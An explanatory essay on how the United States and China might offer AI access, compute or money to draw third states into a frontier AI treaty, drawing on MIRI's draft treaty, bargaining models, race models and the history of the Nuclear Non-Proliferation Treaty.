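# Offering shared benefits to bring other countries into a US–China treaty on frontier AI

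## Why would two powers that agree to limit AI need to offer anything to other states?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese, so some researchers have proposed that the two governments agree on limits, such as a cap on the size of model that anyone may train or a halt to work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China have signed no such treaty. If they signed one, every other country (a "third state") could continue doing what the two powers had given up, a problem that negotiators on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer also faced. One proposed remedy is for third states to accept the limits too, in return for access to AI, computing power or money.

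Proposals for limits on AI often start from the specialised chips used to train models, because the chips are expensive and can be counted. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. During training, developers run calculations over large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the output is useful. They measure training compute, the total arithmetic involved, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Whoever holds the weights can modify the model or run it, which is called inference. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download.

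*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict limit. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leading figures expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the permitted maximum. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) outside monitored facilities, but people could go on using existing AI systems. A milder treaty could require only testing before release.

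### Where the two governments stand

Washington and Beijing are talking about AI but, as far as the public record shows, not about anything like the MIRI draft. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first round took place just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may develop. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident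 channel*, the next exchange was due by November.

The Dialogue took place at least in part. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but public reporting does not make clear whether officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue.

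The Shenzhen talks produced mostly oral statements. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", though he had been reluctant to add any in September. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report cited in Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent added that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China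 leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. VOA also reported that Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The US and Chinese presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December 2026. Until they agree on a limit, any claim about how other states would respond to one is a forecast, and the best evidence for it comes from older treaties on other subjects.

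### How a third state could undo the limit

Even if the talks did end in a limit on development, some states might remain outside it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, has listed what such states could do. One of them could train the forbidden system itself. It could also host other people's projects. A laboratory in a member state might move its research to unmonitored territory, perhaps with its own government's quiet help. Researchers might also leave on their own, and because few people can advance the frontier, a handful of arrivals could make a large difference to a small programme. A country with data centres could also rent them to developers abroad, who would not need to own chips or relocate.

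The United States has already run into the rental problem. Its export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but those companies have been able to rent computing power in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules on such access on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Unlike a treaty, these controls are imposed by one power on the other, but they have the same gap, because the hardware sits in a third country, under that country's laws.

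If a developer in a third state trained a model above the ceiling and published its weights, people inside the treaty area could download it the same day and run it on chips they lawfully held for inference. The MIRI team argues more generally that inference becomes more dangerous once outsiders have better models than members do.

Third states can also weaken a treaty without running a forbidden project. Companies that bear no compliance costs can undercut those that do, which gives the disadvantaged companies a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Members also have to pay for monitoring each country outside the agreement, and the two powers have more reason to suspect each other of working through a friendly outsider. Governments can foresee these problems, and a government that expects a less cautious country to overtake it has a good reason not to sign.

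Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt globally, they write, the next closest developer would undermine the agreement, "likely in a couple of years".

This figure is best read as an informed guess by people who favour a worldwide halt. The passage cites another work for it but gives no method or range, and it does not name the country or company that would come next. It also says that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so the estimate concerns only catching up and tells us little about when a dangerous system would arrive. After a halt, the two years could shrink if out-of-work researchers took their knowledge abroad, or stretch considerably if the two powers cut off the chip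 supply.

Even so, a rough guess may be enough for the halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind, which could last decades. The treaty would fail early whether the next developer needed two years or six. For a short pause, perhaps a year while laboratories test a new generation of systems, the same estimate would mean that the two powers could safely ignore third states. The case for offering those states anything therefore gets stronger the longer the limit is meant to last.

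The case also gets stronger as the ceiling gets lower. If an H100 delivers 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. A thousand would reach the ceiling in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million, before buildings, networking and staff. Many governments could afford that. They would still need the expertise, and a run of this size would not match the best existing models. But with a ceiling this low, the two powers would have to worry about many more countries than the few that could compete at the frontier.

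### Could the two powers simply insist?

The United States and China might not need to offer other states anything, because they could keep chips from any state that refuses to join. The MIRI team takes this idea seriously, and with good reason, because the supply chain is narrow. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, dominate the market for the necessary memory. The team argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already own would wear out and become obsolete. The team concludes that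 an agreement can work without every country joining.

I̶f this is right, the two powers have to win over fewer states than the leakage problem suggests.

The two powers would still need to win over some other states. The choke points that make the strategy possible lie largely in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so the two powers could not cut off the world's chips without those countries' consent and help. Even after a cutoff, existing chips would take years to wear out. Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs, although the MIRI team thinks that a state with little hardware would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

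Forcing other states to comply has its own dangers. The draft treaty allows escalating measures against a state that heads for superintelligence, from sanctions through cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. The MIRI team concedes that members might abandon the treaty and join the race if they were unsure such measures would succeed. That is a good reason to have as few holdouts as possible before anyone resorts to sabotage, so the team recommends combining penalties with inducements, chiefly access to the coalition's computing clusters. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. They may be right, but they offer little evidence for this political prediction.

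### What kind of offer this is

In a benefit-sharing bargain, a state accepts restraint in return for technology, access or money. This differs from aid, because donors may attach conditions to how a recipient spends the money but do not normally ask it to give up a technology. It also differs from ordinary trade, in which a company selling computing time is paid by the customer and the customer's government makes no commitment.

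A bargain can be hard to distinguish from a threat. In principle, a proposal is a threat if a state that refuses it loses something it already had, and an offer otherwise. But the same treaty can be an offer to one country and a threat to another. Suppose a coalition supplies AI chips to its members and denies them to everyone else. A country that export controls already shut out of the market would join to gain access to chips. A country that buys the same chips freely today would join to avoid losing them, so the coalition has in effect threatened it.

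It also matters whether the offer is meant to get a state to join, to make it comply afterwards, or to keep it from leaving. A payment on signature may persuade a state to join without giving it any reason to comply or stay, because it has the money whatever it does next. Access that continues only while the state keeps its side of the agreement (conditional access) gives it a reason to do both. Giving a state its own chips or model weights is more troublesome, since it can keep them if it leaves.

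The MIRI team's two nuclear examples illustrate that a state that joins a treaty may still leave or violate it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, then withdrew and built the bomb. Iran remained a party while, on the team's account, it tried to develop one. To guard against a withdrawal like North Korea's, the draft AI treaty would require a departing state to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would leave it open to countermeasures afterwards if it races for superintelligence. A government that had decided to leave might not cooperate for those twelve months.

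### Which third states matter, and for what

Third states differ greatly in how much harm they could do to a treaty. Capable developers, meaning countries with companies or institutes that could train advanced models themselves, pose the most direct risk. France, where Mistral trains its own models, is a plausible example. The next developer in the MIRI estimate would probably come from such a country. The treaty requires a real sacrifice from these countries, because they must give up a project they could otherwise pursue.

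Other countries own many chips but have no leading developer, and some Gulf states may come to be in this position with the large data centres they are building. These countries matter because of what they could host or rent out. The MIRI team calls it vital that they join, and expects them to be persuadable because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. American policy could change the size of this group. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. If he followed through, fewer chips would end up in third states, but Washington would also have less computing power there to offer as an inducement.

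The treaty depends more on the few chip suppliers than on anyone else outside the two powers. Taiwan or the Netherlands could do the treaty great damage without training any models, just by continuing to sell to customers outside the agreement. A stock of chips runs down only if nobody replenishes it, so the suppliers' cooperation also determines how long the owners of many chips remain a problem. Suppliers would lose sales by joining, and access to AI models would not obviously make up for that.

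Most countries have little AI industry and could not train a frontier model soon. They could still shelter a relocated laboratory or a group of researchers with rented chips, and they would have to prevent this under the treaty. The MIRI team expects smaller countries to be among the most hesitant, because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. It suggests that richer members share those costs and provide technical help. Smaller countries give up little by accepting a limit they could not reach anyway, so an offer to them might need to cover little more than the cost of taking part.

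These categories overlap. South Korea supplies memory chips and has AI developers of its own, so it could ask for compensation on both counts.

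## When is an offer large enough to make a state accept limits?

South Korea and a small country with no AI industry would want very different things from a treaty, but both governments would make the same comparison before signing. They would weigh what membership brings against what they could have by staying out. In symbols, a state joins if

qA + M − C ≥ O − P

Here A is the value to the state of the access to AI models, chips or computing time that the two powers promise it, and q is the probability that this access arrives. M is money. C is the burden of membership, including the projects the state gives up and the inspections it must accept. O is the outside option, or what the state can obtain if it refuses, and P is any penalty that members impose on it for refusing.

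Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, and ministries within one government would probably disagree about them. The condition is still useful for working out why an offer fails and what might rescue it. Take an illustrative state, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. It values the promised access at 10, puts the chance of delivery at 0.9, would receive 1 in money and would bear costs of 4. Joining is worth 9 + 1 − 4 = 6. Its outside option is worth 5 and it faces no penalty, so it joins. Small changes are enough to reverse the decision:

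| Illustrative case | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Chance of delivery falls to 0.6 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Chance of delivery is 0.6, with a penalty of 2 | 3 | 3 | Indifferent |
| Chance of delivery is 0.9, outside option rises to 8 | 6 | 8 | No |

If the chance of delivery falls to 0.6, the state refuses because it doubts the promise. The two powers could persuade it to join with guarantees that raise the chance to 0.8, or by offering 2 more in money. If the outside option rises to 8, guarantees are not enough, because joining would be worth only 7 even if delivery were certain. A negotiator cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the state doubts the promise or has a better outside option.

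A penalty costs nothing if the threat of it is enough, but the threat has to be credible. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies how treaties attract and hold members, warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members lose sales when they cut off a customer, so the customer may doubt the threat. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did restrict trade with non-members, so such threats are not always empty.

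The two powers could also lower C. C includes the loss of freedom to change course later, and a government's view of AI may change quickly. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that signatories would therefore prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, and recommends a notice period of four months. That period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to reach the ceiling. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. By contrast, MIRI's draft would bind a departing state for twelve months. An easier exit makes the treaty more attractive to join, but the two powers get less in return for the benefits they offer.

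The condition covers only the decision to join, but Barrett insists that a treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation. Suppose that giving up research accounts for 3 of the illustrative state's costs of 4. If the state joins and secretly continues the research, it recovers the 3 but risks losing access worth 9, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in three. A benefit handed over in full at signing would not deter cheating in this way.

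### Why a safer world adds little to the incentive

The treaty's main purpose is to lower the risk of catastrophe, but the condition leaves out this benefit because a state enjoys it whether or not it joins. Suppose the lower risk is worth 20 to the illustrative state, twice as much as the promised access. If the treaty would hold up equally well without that state, the 20 counts towards both joining and staying out, so it cancels out.

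Every treaty that protects something everyone shares is vulnerable to what economists call free-riding. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the observation that once countries cooperate to protect the climate or the ozone layer, each would do even better by leaving the work to the others. Nobody can force a country to join, and members can withdraw, so the agreement has to be in each member's own interest.

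Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. He used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough. The result does not rule out a worldwide AI treaty, but it shows why goodwill is unreliable. In such games countries punish a defector by withdrawing their own cooperation, which hurts them too. The United States and China would hardly restart a race they both feared just because one small country had refused to sign.

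Safety does count when a state's own decision changes the outcome. If the illustrative state's refusal raised the chance of the treaty failing by one percentage point, the reduction in risk would add only 0.2 to the value of joining. For a capable developer, or a chip supplier such as the Netherlands, the increase might be 25 points, which would add 5 and make joining worthwhile even with an outside option of 8. So the countries that could do the treaty most harm also have the strongest reason of their own to join, provided they believe in the danger. A government that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched would value safety at close to zero instead of 20, and the two powers would have to win it over with other benefits.

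### The reward must be something outsiders cannot get

A benefit gives a state a reason to sign only to the extent that the state could not get it otherwise. If access is worth 10 to a state that could get 7 of that without signing, the offer is worth only 3 as an inducement. The benefit therefore has to be excludable, meaning that its providers can keep it from states that do not join.

Access to AI models may be too small an offer to make a state accept limits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that deliberate sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. They noted that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, and that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier. But they also found that price still mattered, since moderate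 use of a leading commercial model cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A discount would have been worth something in those countries, although prices were falling fast.

A ceiling on training could further reduce the value of privileged access to the best permitted models. If the leading developers can no longer train larger models, the free models already in circulation may catch up. Computing power holds its value better as an inducement, because a chip can do only a limited amount of work at once and its owner decides who uses it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

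The United States and China could withhold some benefits but would not want to. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit harms everyone. AI tools that detect disease outbreaks or stop cyberattacks from spreading may be similar. A third state that expects to receive such benefits anyway has no reason to give anything up for them.

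### How a state could raise its price

The two powers would also have to guess at O, the value of a state's outside option, which each state knows better than they do. If its outside option were 5, the state in the example would accept the original offer without any money. But if it could persuade the negotiators that its outside option was 8, it could hold out for a payment of 3. To persuade them, its government might announce a national frontier model or sign a letter of intent for a huge data centre, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it was bluffing.

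An offer could also lead states to do something worse than bluff. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a discussion of how the US government could use AI benefits as a bargaining tool, Justen (2024) warns that states expecting a reward for slowing down may speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. The offer would then have created some of the projects the treaty is meant to prevent.

Making every state the same offer would remove the reason to exaggerate outside options, but it is expensive. An offer large enough to persuade a state with an outside option of 8 gives a state with an outside option of 5 three units more than it needs. A compromise would be to tie payments to something inspectors can count, such as the chips a country had installed before negotiations began, so that a data centre built to gain bargaining power would earn nothing. That would still undervalue a country with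 excellent researchers and few chips.

### Making each signature depend on the others

Many treaties deal with part of the free-riding problem through a minimum-participation clause. As the IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements* explains, such an agreement binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it, and sometimes until particular countries have. Almost all international environmental treaties have one of these clauses, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which adds that little is known about how well they work.

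In theory, requiring a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty takes effect helps in two ways. Ratifying early becomes less risky, because a state does not have to restrain itself while its rivals carry on. And if the treaty is one ratification short, the last state decides whether it takes effect. That state can't refuse and still get the benefit of a safer world, so the benefit gives it a reason to ratify.

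An entry-into-force threshold only works if it is set in the right place. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, Barrett (2002) complained that the Kyoto Protocol's threshold was so low that the treaty could enter into force while limiting less than a third of global emissions. Counting countries could be a worse mistake in an AI treaty, because sixty states without a single large data centre could bring it into force while Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea stayed out. The clause would have to name the countries that matter, or require members to hold a minimum share of the world's chips or chip production.

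However, naming a country in the clause gives it a veto, which it could use to demand more money. The threat to abandon the treaty if that country refuses to join may also be hard to believe. If the US and China were frightened enough of superintelligence to agree on a halt, they would probably not give it up because South Korea was holding out, and South Korea would know this. It might be better for the US and Chinese limits to start at once, and for only the third states' obligations to wait until the others in that group had joined. France could then sign without worrying that South Korea would take advantage of its restraint.

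### When a state wants power as well as benefits

So far A has been a benefit that doesn't make a state much stronger relative to the two powers. Justen calls this benefit sharing, and his examples include financial aid and monitored access to advanced models. He reserves "power sharing" for transfers that significantly change the balance between giver and recipient, such as handing over the weights of a frontier model or granting a veto over how developers build and use the most advanced systems. He admits that the line is blurry. Even financial aid can start to resemble power sharing if the amount is large enough and the giver cannot take it back.

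Justen argues that benefits may not be enough to persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. His main example is China. If China stopped developing the most advanced systems in return for benefits from the United States, it would have to worry that Washington would later break its word and keep sole control of a powerful technology. China would then have made a large sacrifice for very little. Power sharing could protect China by giving it some way to hold the United States to the bargain, so it raises both q and A in the condition.

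The argument also makes sense for a third state such as France. Before it signs, France can threaten to continue developing its own models. Some years after signing, its researchers may have moved abroad and its companies turned to other work, so the threat would be much weaker. A French government that foresaw this would want leverage it could still use after giving up its programme. Countries that never had a programme lose no such leverage, and for most of them benefits alone could be enough.

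Justen offers this as reasoning rather than as a finding from past agreements. His precedent for strategic benefit sharing, the Marshall Plan, is of limited help because the United States was paying for European recovery, not paying countries to give up rival technology programmes. But if he is right, the form of power offered matters a great deal. Giving France the weights of a frontier model would make the limits harder to enforce, whereas giving it a vote on when to raise the training ceiling would not. Washington and Beijing would, however, have to accept that a third government could overrule them.

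### Could sharing technology make a race worse?

Dennis and colleagues raise a more basic worry. If sharing AI technology narrows the gap between a leader and a laggard, the laggard has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. They base this warning on a mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft whose results are more mixed than the warning suggests.

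In the model, two states compete to be first to deploy a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. More capable versions are more likely to win the race, but until a state reaches level 3, where the technology is safe, they are also more likely to cause a disaster, in which both states lose 1. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount e, called enmity. Because e is between 0 and 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

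A laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2 can deploy only a crude version of the capability, which it barely understands. If it does not much mind losing, or if the crude version seldom works, it waits. Catching up then lets it deploy the same capability more safely, so it may join in, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Dennis and colleagues have this result in mind. But if enmity is high and the crude version works fairly often, the laggard takes the risk of deploying it while still behind. In that case, catching up makes the laggard more careful, and the overall risk falls.

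Stafford and colleagues prove that, for some ranges of the other parameters, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the crude version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. When this product is very low (no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment), both states wait until the technology is safe. In a middle range, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one, and above a further threshold the unequal race is more dangerous. When the model is extended to three states, two leaders and one laggard are, in some intermediate cases, safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. The United States, China and a third state could well fit that description, and helping the third state to catch up would then increase the danger.

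These results do not apply directly to a treaty with verified limits. In the model, the laggard catches up through its own research, and neither side can choose to share. The model also has no inspectors and no ceiling, so a state that learns how to build a more capable system is free to deploy it. Under a treaty with good verification, a third state could learn a lot from the leaders but could not use that knowledge to exceed the ceiling without others noticing. The narrower gap would matter if inspectors missed a secret project, or if the treaty collapsed and the race restarted with more countries close to the front. It would also matter for anything the treaty left out. For example, a cap on training would not stop states from competing over military uses of the models they were allowed to have.

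Even sharing safety research could backfire in the model, because states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid deploying their most capable versions when each deployment carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, but always deploy them when the risk is below about 17 per cent. A verified ceiling would also limit this risk-taking, but only for the systems it covered.

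Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, built a model in which the leader can share its discoveries, and found that sharing can prevent a race. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery it passes on an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. With one set of parameter values, the deal holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather not share. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even if one side cannot check whether the other is complying.

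Stafford and Trager also found cases in which sharing technology works but paying cash does not. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

In the model, however, the leader keeps working towards the most powerful AI while the laggard gives it up. Under a US–China limit, the leaders would stop too, so they would not pull ahead in the same way, and payments might last longer than the model implies. The third state's bargaining power could still fade, as in the French case.

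## Did the promise of peaceful nuclear technology bring states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, also rivals, made other countries a similar offer when they drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to renounce them in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Diplomats often call this arrangement a "grand bargain". By 2021 all but five of the world's states had joined (Rebecca Davis Gibbons, *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, 2021).

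The archives suggest that access to nuclear technology mattered a good deal to a few important countries, but mainly after suppliers had hinted that they might cut those countries off. The treaty therefore seems a less encouraging precedent for trading AI access for restraint than it would be if the promise of technology had brought in most of its members.

### Technology first, conditions later

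President Eisenhower made the original offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not divert it to weapons. The proposed pool of nuclear fuel never materialised, and the United States and other suppliers mostly dealt directly with individual countries.

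These countries usually had to promise to use the reactor or fuel they received for peaceful purposes, but they did not have to promise never to build a bomb by other means. Inspections also covered only particular goods and sites. According to *NPT dan Perkembangannya*, training slides from Indonesia's national research agency (BRIN), the IAEA first applied safeguards (inspections and accounting) to uranium that Canada supplied to Japan in 1959. The agency extended its rules to research reactors in 1961 and to all reactors in 1965. Even so, a country could run one reactor under inspection and another without it.

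Indonesia got its first reactor on these easy terms from the American company General Atomics. It opened in Bandung in 1965, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's nuclear horizon* (2024). In July of that year President Sukarno announced that Indonesia would soon produce an atom bomb, as NTI's *Nonproliferation Tiger* recounts. Nothing came of the plan, and his successor, Suharto, accepted IAEA safeguards. But Indonesia had its reactor five years before it signed the NPT, and a government that could get such help without renouncing nuclear weapons had little reason to renounce them for it later.

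### What Article IV promises

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article II commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, a much broader commitment than earlier inspections of particular goods. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Gibbons calls this clause a "watered down" response to states that wanted a firmer commitment.

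The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology is in Article IV. Its first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect the ban on weapons. States already had this right, but stating it reassured those that feared the treaty would hold back their industries. The second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those in a position to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in member states without nuclear weapons, and must consider the needs of developing countries.

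This wording does not specify what a member is owed. No supplier has to deliver a particular reactor at a particular price, and a supplier that refuses a sale can argue that the sale was not "possible". The treaty created no fund to pay for assistance and no court to hear complaints. It also left open whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel, both of which can yield material for bombs. The United States has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged such a right, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*.

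Article IV was also a weak inducement because the benefit was barely excludable, in the sense used in the previous section: members could still sell nuclear goods to outsiders. Article III requires only that safeguards cover the goods sold and any nuclear material used in them. Members are supposed to favour one another when they give assistance, but the treaty does not reserve nuclear trade for them.

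The negotiators may not have seen Article IV as part of a bargain. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), an archival study of why several states ratified the treaty, cites earlier research by Swango, who found no shared understanding during the negotiations that states would receive nuclear assistance in exchange for renouncing weapons. Swango also found that Washington was unwilling to use fuel supplies to force anyone to join.

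### What changed after 1974

President Nixon took the same view. At a meeting in January 1969 he ruled out any "arm twisting" of other states over the treaty, and a formal directive to the US government followed a week later. In May 1974 a senior Italian diplomat, Roberto Ducci, pointed out that the United States was still supplying nuclear material to countries that had not joined. Italy had signed but not ratified, and Ducci saw no sign that further delay would endanger its fuel supply.

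That same month India tested a nuclear device, and the main suppliers began to change their policies. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) argues that most of them made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that this was an effective way to get states to join the NPT. Gibbons names Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among the states that joined partly to obtain Western technology.

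Canada, which had helped build India's nuclear programme, moved fastest. By March 1975 it was refusing new nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the treaty. The United States tightened its policy more slowly. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons depend on safeguards at all their nuclear facilities. A country could accept such safeguards without joining the NPT, but most did so by joining.

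The table gives the dates for Gibbons's three countries and for Italy and South Korea, the other two that O'Mahoney studied.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Technology at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 | Canadian power and research reactors |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Canadian uranium, American fuel and loans |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | American nuclear fuel and equipment, Canadian uranium |
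| Indonesia | 2 March 1970 | 12 July 1979 | Research reactors and technical help |
| Egypt | 1 July 1968 | 26 February 1981 | Power reactors |

All five states signed the treaty years before they ratified it, so their governments had already accepted it in principle. That leaves open why they went on to ratify.

### Japan and the fear of losing fuel

Japan is the best documented of Gibbons's three cases. Its nuclear power industry depended on imported fuel, and supporters of ratification argued that Japan might eventually lose its American supply if it stayed out of the treaty. In June 1974 the United States weakened this argument by announcing plans to supply reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. A Japanese nuclear official reported that opponents of the treaty "immediately seized upon" the deals as evidence that Japan could get fuel without ratifying.

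The US government then repaired some of the damage. It told Egypt and Israel that they would have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and neither deal went ahead before Japan ratified. The supplier governments met in London in 1975 to coordinate their export rules. That September, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of nuclear materials and equipment. By early 1976 Japanese industry was convinced that future supplies depended on the treaty. A government representative told a parliamentary committee that staying outside it would harm Japan's nuclear power production.

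However, the United States caused part of the delay. In January 1972 Nixon privately told the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might take its time over the treaty and so keep potential enemies worried. He then asked Sato to forget the remark. Kissinger confirmed in 1973 that this was still American policy. Word spread in Tokyo, and opponents of the treaty argued that the United States did not really want Japan to join. Kissinger and President Ford later had to assure the Japanese repeatedly that it did.

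Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections during these years, so O'Mahoney doesn't claim that fuel was the only consideration. He does call the leverage of the United States and Canada crucial, and the documents support him. They also show that a supplier can quickly weaken its own offer. The American promise to Japan lost much of its force as soon as the United States seemed ready to give countries outside the treaty the same thing.

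### Italy and South Korea

The pressure on Italy was blunter. When the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March 1975, his delegation promised only that Canada would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium once Italy had ratified the NPT. American officials hinted that Congress might obstruct loans for Italian nuclear power stations if Italy did not ratify. Italy asked for a waiver that would have let it benefit from a European safeguards agreement without joining the NPT, but learned that the agreement would not take effect until every country concerned had joined the treaty.

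Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that Italy had decided to ratify the treaty because Western countries had made their uranium deliveries conditional on it. This is better evidence than a speech about peace and cooperation, since Moro had little reason to exaggerate foreign pressure to his own diplomat. But Italy ratified on the same day as West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, so its European partners probably influenced at least the timing.

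O'Mahoney shows that President Park of South Korea decided to ratify the treaty before the US Senate resolution that many scholars credited for the decision. That resolution, introduced on 7 March 1975, would have held up a loan for a Korean reactor. On 19 December 1974, the Canadian cabinet had made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor. Korean ministers agreed on 23 January 1975 to recommend ratification, and by 26 February a Canadian diplomat had learned in confidence that Park had decided to ratify.

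The condition got South Korea to ratify the treaty but not to comply with it. The government continued its secret weapons programme until December 1976, when American threats and technical failure persuaded it to cancel the programme.

Italy and Japan would have lost supplies they already relied on, so by the definition used earlier they faced a threat more than an offer. South Korea did not yet have the reactors, so its case was closer to an offer. In all three cases, the inducement was something specific that a named supplier could withhold. None of these governments seems to have ratified because of the general promise in Article IV.

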